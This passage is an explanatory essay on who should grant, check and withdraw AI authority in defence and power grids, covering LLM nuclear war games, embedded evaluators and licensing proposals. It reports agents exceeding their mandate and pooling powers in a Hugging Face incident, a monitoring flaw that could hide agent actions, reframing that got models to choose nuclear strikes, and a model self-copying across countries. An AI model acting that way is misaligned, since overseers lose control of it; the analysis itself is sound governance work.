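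None of this gives an AI final authority, since a command that buys and deploys drones can also withdraw them. Testing is the greater concern. Hegseth wants to test systems in realistic exercises and, where possible, in combat. The Senate draft would have the Pentagon's independent testing office check that autonomous weapons work against an enemy who adapts, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

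### Anthropic and "all lawful uses"

A supplier can also set limits, as Anthropic did in a dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon later wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. It said that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons. When negotiations failed, Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws in March 2026.

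In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of the two designations, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September by two votes to one. The panel delayed the effect of its decision, and Anthropic said it was considering an appeal to the full court.

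In the ruling reported in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority's reasoning concerns control more than politics. The majority held that Anthropic could enforce its terms by training them into the model, so the Pentagon reasonably feared that a defence system might "fail to engage" at a critical moment. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress passed the law to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to target an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

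The Pentagon is right to object to hidden or uncertain limits. A commander who does not know when a system will refuse cannot plan around it, and an unelected company should not be able to disable a country's air defences during an attack. But the danger comes from relying on Claude for something essential. The Pentagon could avoid it by using Claude only where a refusal would do little harm, or by keeping a second system ready.

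Anthropic's point about reliability is also sound, and a promise to keep to "all lawful uses" does not address it. No American law generally forbids autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, so such a promise leaves the most important limits to the Pentagon itself. If Congress passed the Senate committee's rules, companies would have less reason to write their own limits, and the Pentagon would have less reason to fear that limits would vary by supplier.

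### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have used games to test how language models behave when they make the decisions themselves. In an early experiment, Rivera and colleagues (2024) put copies of one model in charge of eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. They tested five models this way, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, all now several generations old. All five escalated at first, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, though peaceful actions were more common.

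Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more elaborate test. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself, which made 21 games and 329 turns. A turn had three stages:

1. The model assessed the situation, its opponent and its own judgement.
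2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced an intention in public and chose an action in private, which could be different.

Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and revealed this only to the affected side.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
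|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons, or went further | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened strategic nuclear strikes, or went further | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Each model took part only 14 times, counting both sides when a model played itself, so one game more or less changes these percentages by about seven points. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents reduced their escalation after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks.

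GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the scenario. It used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with a deadline. Payne did not vary the deadline separately from the rest of the scenario, so other differences between the scenarios may explain part of the increase.

The accident rule caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. In one of them, the model had ordered strikes it called "strictly limited to military targets", which was already a severe choice, and the program turned this into full nuclear war. Only Gemini chose such a war deliberately, and it did so once. Two of the three all-out wars therefore happened because there was no check between a faulty order and its execution, of the kind that codes and two-person rules are meant to provide.

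#### What a game can show

A war game can show that a model is capable of a certain behaviour and what tends to prompt it. If GPT-5.2 seems peaceful in ten tests without a deadline, a defence ministry now has good reason to run another ten with a deadline.

A game cannot show how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. Nobody dies in Payne's simulation, every game produced a winner, and the instructions gave the leaders personalities, including one described as unpredictable, so some of the recklessness may be role-playing. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that wording alone can determine whether a model takes part. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine tested would make the same decision when it was presented as a move in an academic game.

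Real leaders also have staff, allies and conflicting reports, and a model would probably advise them before it replaced them. To find out whether such advice is dangerous, researchers would need to give it to experienced officers in an exercise and compare their decisions with those of officers who did not receive it. Payne compares his models with history and theory, but no people played his game, though he cites a 2024 study in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

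The war games do not prove that a model would start a nuclear war, but they also do not support the claim that today's models would be calmer than people.

### Petrov's false alarm

The most famous argument for keeping people involved in nuclear decisions comes from a false alarm in 1983. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a Soviet satellite system signalled that an American missile was on its way, and then four more. His job was to pass warnings to his superiors, but he told them this one was a malfunction. Investigators later concluded that sunlight on high clouds had set off the warnings.

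Petrov had no authority to launch anything, so his case concerns the information that reaches a leader. An automatic system could have forwarded the alarm as genuine that night without breaking a rule that only the head of state may order a launch. The Soviet leaders would then have had a few minutes to decide how to respond, based on a false report.

Stanislav Petrov had reasons to judge that the Soviet warning of five American missiles in 1983 was false. A surprise attack would probably have involved hundreds of missiles, the satellite system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. But he later said he had been only about half sure, and another officer might have decided differently. A program could also apply the rule that five missiles are too few for a real attack, if its designers had thought of it. That rule would not have caught the false alarm of November 1979,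 when a training scenario on American warning computers displayed a massive Soviet attack. Officers discovered the mistake by checking the satellites and radars directly.

Some assumed figures show why a check of this kind matters so much. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, that a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks, and that it gives one false alarm a year. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is

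(0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 1/365) = 0.0036

or about 1 in 280. If an independent system of the same quality sounds its alarm on the same day, the chance rises to about 57 per cent. Even two very good systems that agree would leave a leader almost as unsure as Petrov was, and they would give less assurance if both could mistake the same cloud for a missile.

A person and an AI would have to weigh the same risks before retaliating, and the AI might do it better. The case for human authority over that decision rests on the harm a mistake would cause. If a country can survive waiting, its leader should wait. A country with missile submarines hidden at sea can still retaliate hours later, so it does not need a machine that decides in seconds.

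The opposite argument is that automation can make waiting safer. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter. By most accounts, it could let officers in a protected bunker order a launch if sensors detected nuclear explosions and the leadership had stopped responding. Leaders who trusted it had less reason to strike on an uncertain warning. Payne also mentions research suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more believable because they reduce human control. However, if a threat is believable because nobody can stop it, it could also be carried out after a false alarm. On those same accounts, Perimeter avoided the worst of this problem because officers still made the final choice.

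### Weapons that must fire within seconds

Missile defence seems to be the clearest exception to human control. Suppose an anti-ship missile travelling at 700 metres per second appears over the horizon, 20 kilometres away. It will hit the ship in

20,000 ÷ 700 = 29 seconds

A ship's crew has to detect, identify and shoot down an incoming missile in less time than many people take to read an alarm. Holding fire by default is sensible before most attacks, but here it would mean losing the ship. The US Navy's Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends ships at close range, therefore has a mode in which it fires by itself. It also has a mode in which it indicates targets and waits for permission, as SlashGear's *Mixing AI And The Military Can Be Dangerous* explains.

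The captain decides whether to switch on the automatic mode and can switch it off. The gun can reach only what comes close to the ship, and it cannot send the ship into battle. Its authority is delegated, like a relay's. Directive 3000.09 makes a similar allowance by not requiring the senior review for supervised systems that defend ships and bases against very fast attacks.

Automated air-defence weapons still kill people by mistake. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. The operators could in principle have stopped the system, but they had little time and little reason to doubt what they saw. Friendly aircraft therefore had to be protected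 before that point, for instance by safe corridors and reliable identification signals.

The need for speed also depends on the target. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer describe a missile attack on a school in Iran in 2026 that killed 175 people, most of them young girls. Some people speculated that Claude had played a part. The technology scholar Kevin Baker put much more of the blame on Maven, the military's targeting software, and on the officials behind it. In his account, Maven relied on information from when the school was part of a military compound, which it no longer was by 2016. Defenders have no time to check a database when a missile is incoming, but a school is a fixed target, so somebody could have looked at a recent photograph before anyone fired.

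## Proposed institutions for granting, checking and withdrawing AI authority

Up-to-date information about what an AI is doing in a control room helps only if someone has the duty to check it and the power to intervene. Someone also has to grant the AI its authority, withdraw it when necessary and answer for any harm. A power company that did all of this alone would be judging its own work. Several proposals from 2026 would divide these responsibilities among different bodies, and a few arrangements already operate, mostly inside AI companies.

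### Who may grant authority

Saparning objects that audits and risk frameworks describe an AI system without settling whether it may run in a particular place for a particular purpose. His deployment authorisation scheme, published in January 2026, would settle this with a licence. The licence covers a deployment and not a model, so a power company might get permission to let a model summarise alarms but not to let the same model operate breakers. The procedure has four steps:

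1. The company describes the deployment: the model, its data, the actions it can take, the role of people, the means of shutting it down and the intended use.
2. The company submits evidence, such as test results and security reports. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from each file, reveals any later change to the file.
3. Assessors check that no required evidence is missing and apply Saparning's five minimum scores, which vary with the country and the use.
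4. The company receives an approval, an approval with conditions or a refusal. An approval comes as a digitally signed certificate with an expiry date.

The central rule is

approve if min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ τ

where R is risk, A alignment, E effects on third parties, C control, T auditability and τ (tau) the minimum. As written, the rule is backwards for two of the scores. Saparning defines R as the expected probability and severity of harm, and E as the size of the effects on third parties, so high values are bad. With a minimum of 70, a system with a risk score of 90 would pass and one with a score of 5 would fail. He presumably means scores for safety, and using 100 − R and 100 − E would repair the rule.

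The hashes also prove less than he claims. They show only that nobody has changed a test report since the company submitted it. If the company invented the results beforehand, the hash will match, so an assessor still has to repeat some of the tests.

The scheme's weakest point is its single scoring layer. Saparning expects every major deployment to pass through it and presents the resulting lock-in as a commercial advantage, but an error there could let the same fault through at every power company at once. Several assessors with different tests would reduce this danger, although companies might then look for the most lenient one.

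Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, would spread the power to grant authority more widely. Their model, published in February, treats some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside the people, the state and businesses. This is a claim about what the systems do, and it gives them no legal personality or moral status. Borrowing from James Madison's ideas about the US constitution, they want to prevent any one actor from having the last word everywhere:

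- Communities could refuse an AI system after an assessment of its likely effects.
- The law would bar AI from some decisions, with criminal sentencing and asylum as possible examples.
- People could override AI in high-stakes uses.
- An AI's authority to decide would lapse unless somebody renewed it.
- An independent body could demand documents and impose penalties.

The expiry rule addresses a familiar failure, in which a government adopts a system during an emergency and never gives it up. The proposal that AI and the other actors should check each other is much less convincing. Under the US constitution, each branch of government has lawful ways to resist the others, such as the president's veto. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues list outpacing regulation and undermining legitimacy through misinformation among AI's checks on the state, and nobody would want a constitution to grant those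 powers. The scheme makes more sense if three human actors share control over AI and the AI has no powers of its own. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also warn of "governance theater", in which committees multiply and decisions stall.

### How much an agent may do before it asks

A licence can permit a kind of action without limiting how often an agent takes it. In *AI Infrastructure Needs Authority Budgets Before Agents Get the Keys*, Tsipursky proposes an "authority budget", which is the most power an agent can exercise before a person approves more. In his example, an agent that helps manage a communications network could read the network's measurements and recommend changes, but it would need approval to reroute traffic, reset passwords, change bills or spend money. Its permissions would expire, and staff could stop it quickly. Tsipursky is a consultant who helps companies adopt AI, and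 his article doesn't test the idea.

His budget only lists permissions, so it also needs a cap on the total, like the one Knight Capital lacked. Suppose an agent may shift up to 10 megawatts between power lines without approval. If it does this 30 times in an hour, it can move 300 megawatts without breaking the rule. A cap of 40 megawatts an hour would stop it after four 10-megawatt shifts.

Tsipursky adds that agents can combine their powers, as those in the Hugging Face incident did. If ten agents each have an allowance of 40 megawatts, the grid is exposed to 400 megawatts. A single allowance attached to the equipment and shared by all the agents would be safer. Someone outside the team that profits from the agents should set the amount, because that team will always have a reason to ask for more.

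### Who watches

The outside evaluators with the deepest access to AI currently work inside the companies that develop it. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to bring in evaluators with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

METR had started work at Anthropic by 15 October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit,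 needs approval before it publishes its review of Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons risks.

OpenAI named four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November:

- Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI.
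- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's own alignment tests, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

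Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of Altman's promise. Under the terms he quotes, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can, however, disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

In an earlier, smaller pilot in July and August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI says it has repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs. The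 public received a broad summary of the 61-page report given to OpenAI.

Embedded evaluation therefore addresses the risk that a company will miss its own blind spots. Its weakest point is independence, since the companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI. The terms these companies have announced let evaluators inspect and report, but do not give them the power to stop a model.

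#### The White House accord and state law

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and send the reports to an independent committee of its board. The accord creates no new legal requirements. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also provides no common test method or government-appointed auditor, so the companies could each pass a quite different audit.

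By early December the accord had mainly produced a timetable. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, which was also the target date for their board committees' first review.

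State laws can turn some of these promises into duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. The act does not require an independent audit, but Illinois legislators have taken up a measure that would make developers hire an outside auditor every year. Companies could not skip a compulsory audit, but it would be little better than a voluntary one if they could still choose a friendly auditor.

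The evaluators, the accord and these state measures are all aimed at companies that develop advanced models. An evaluator at OpenAI might find a flaw that affects every grid using an OpenAI model. But none of these arrangements checks which breakers a power company has connected to the model, or whether its staff could run the grid without it. Existing sector rules cover some of this, though regulators wrote most of them for conventional software.

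Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the federal government's new Super Intelligence Force will include companies that run infrastructure in its consultations and publish a report within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. Keith's *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards* (2026) reports that experts at a Washington event in December were still urging AI developers and infrastructure providers to cooperate more.

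### Who can withdraw authority

Saparning would let regulators, insurers and infrastructure operators each end an AI's authorisation without the others' consent. This protects against a power company that keeps a failing system running to save money, and against a regulator that reacts too slowly. Suppose each of the three has a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous fault. The chance that all three miss it is

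0.2³ = 0.008

or less than 1 per cent. But each may also withdraw a sound system by mistake. If the chance of that is 2 per cent a year for each body, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.98³ = 0.059

or about 6 per cent a year. Both results assume that the three bodies judge independently, which they would not do if they all relied on the score on the same certificate.

Cancelling a certificate also doesn't disconnect the system. Saparning writes that a system which no longer complies automatically becomes "legally and economically non-operational", but it can keep opening breakers until somebody cuts its access. An insurer can make the system expensive to keep, but has nobody in the control room to disconnect it.

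#### Nguyen's two conditions

Nobody should have the power to stop AI merely because they are human, in the view of Nguyen Anh Tuan, who heads the Boston Global Forum, a think tank. Nguyen (2026), in *Who May Command?*, argues that command over AI is legitimate only if two conditions hold together:

- The machine has a revocable mandate. An identifiable human authority has knowingly granted it, set specific limits, observes what the machine does and can revoke the mandate immediately. If the machine gets new tools, data or goals, it needs fresh permission.
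- The commander has a legitimate mandate. The authority's power comes from the people it governs, who can see how it uses that power, challenge its decisions and remove it.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face went beyond any mandate people had knowingly given them. Nguyen would apply the same requirement to tests in which a developer removes a model's safeguards, because such tests can affect outsiders. A dictatorship whose AI obeyed every order could meet the condition on machines and still fail the condition on commanders. People who worry about AI-enabled coups fear the same outcome. Nguyen thinks nearly all current work on AI control concerns only the machine's mandate, and would therefore "leave a tyranny in full compliance".

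Taken literally, Nguyen's condition on commanders would forbid an unelected government from using AI for anything consequential, including keeping the electricity on in a hospital. Nguyen might accept that result, though the hospital's patients might object.

Nguyen acknowledges that his two conditions conflict. Revoking any machine's mandate immediately requires comprehensive logs, constant monitoring, a known identity behind every important action, and the means to halt a system wherever it runs. A government with these tools could also use them to watch its opponents and shut down the services they rely on. Nguyen therefore argues that no single laboratory, company, ministry or alliance should hold them, and that outsiders must be able to verify and challenge their use. He recommends a plural body called the AIWS Trust Order, which belongs to an initiative he founded.

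Dividing oversight among several bodies creates a problem that Nguyen leaves open. If they must all agree before stopping an AI, a dangerous system keeps running while they talk, but if any one of them can stop it, one could do so out of malice. For services that can run for a while without AI, one way to ease this problem is to let a single body stop the AI but require two to restart it.

Keeping the switches local also helps. The power to disconnect one company's AI from one grid is useful to a regulator but would be of little help to a dictator. Local switches could fail, however, against an AI that had copied itself onto computers in many countries. Preparing for that case requires wider powers, which bring more of the danger that Nguyen describes.

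### Who answers for harm

Saparning relies mainly on insurance. Insurers would refuse to cover uncertified systems, and after an accident the certification records would help a court decide whether the company had taken reasonable care. Companies would then have a financial reason to be careful even when no regulator was watching.

But insurance works poorly for the worst losses. If a power company has $2 billion of cover and its AI could cause a $50 billion blackout, the premium reflects at most $2 billion of the possible loss. The company can also lose its own assets, but no more than that. A certificate might weaken the incentive to be careful if a company could use it in court to defend a fault its engineers had already noticed.

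Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want those who deploy AI to owe the people it affects a duty similar to the one company directors owe shareholders. They describe a British welfare system that flagged about 200,000 legitimate claims as possible fraud. Claimants had no meaningful way to contest this, because the staff they dealt with relied on the same opaque results. The paper does not settle who should pay for such harm, but it mentions strict liability, under which the deployer pays even if it was not careless, and compensation schemes that do not require proof of fault.

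Strict liability for the operator seems the better starting point for a power grid. The operator can find out whether the model, the sensors or the settings caused a failure, which a household that has lost its heating cannot do. If the model was at fault, the operator could then recover the compensation from the developer.

Courts may also hold developers directly responsible. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general counts the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations, and a judgment could take years.

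### Reconnecting a grid after a blackout

Suppose a storm has blacked out four regions, and the grid operator wants its AI to reconnect them without human approval. To restore a dead grid, staff start a few generators that need no outside power, build small live networks around them and add customers in blocks. If a block is too large, the generators slow down, protective equipment disconnects them and the region goes dark again.

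The operator has a good argument about time. If the job takes 60 steps and each approval takes five minutes, approvals add

60 × 5 = 300 minutes

or five hours, while hospitals burn through their generator fuel. Against that stands Sharma and Pursiainen's rule that people should approve restoration.

However, joining two regions is more dangerous than adding customers inside one, because a mistake can bring down both regions, while a mistake in adding customers will usually black out only that region again. Connecting four regions takes only three joins, so requiring approval for joins alone would add 15 minutes. The regulator should therefore refuse the operator's request as it stands and grant a narrower one.

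| Power | Who holds it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The energy regulator | Licenses the AI to restore power inside each region, after tests on simulated blackouts; the licence ends after a year or a major update |
| Limit | The regulator, with the regional control rooms | Cap the size of each block for all agents together; staff on both sides approve every join |
| Monitor | A grid coordinator that is independent of the operator | Compares the AI's reports with readings from its own meters |
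| Revoke | The operator's shift staff or any regional control room, at once; the regulator, for good | Stop the AI from acting, while areas that already have power keep it |
| Answer for harm | The grid operator | Compensates customers and recovers money from the developer if the model was at fault |

The cap on blocks has to account for higher demand after a blackout. If the cap is 5 per cent of running generation, a block can be up to 50 megawatts when 1,000 megawatts are running. A district that used 40 megawatts before the storm may draw 80 when its power returns, because heaters and refrigerators all start together. The AI would then have to reconnect the district in two parts. When two networks are being joined, an ordinary relay can prevent the breaker from closing if they are out of step, whatever the AI or the staff command.

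As with load shedding, elected officials should set the order for restoring power in advance, and they should also publish it. A government that wanted to leave a hostile city without power would then have to depart openly from the list. The local veto that Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose would not work once restoration had begun, because the line to one town may run through another. Towns could still give their views while officials drew up the list.

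Insurers should not be able to stop the AI halfway through either. They can refuse cover beforehand, when there is time to arrange something else.

A blackout may also cut the communications these checks depend on. Saparning proposes that operators learn of a revoked certificate through online records, but the control room might be unable to reach them. The control room would therefore need a recent copy of the licence and a physical switch that disconnects the AI. If the regions lost contact with one another, the safe course would be to leave them separate, since each could keep restoring power to its own customers.

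Embedded evaluators could help beforehand, for instance by warning the regulator that a model tends to work around refusals. But the regulator would still have to test the handover to people. An operator who cannot take over at step 31 of 60 will hesitate to switch the AI off, so crews would need to practise starting partway through a restoration as well as from the beginning.
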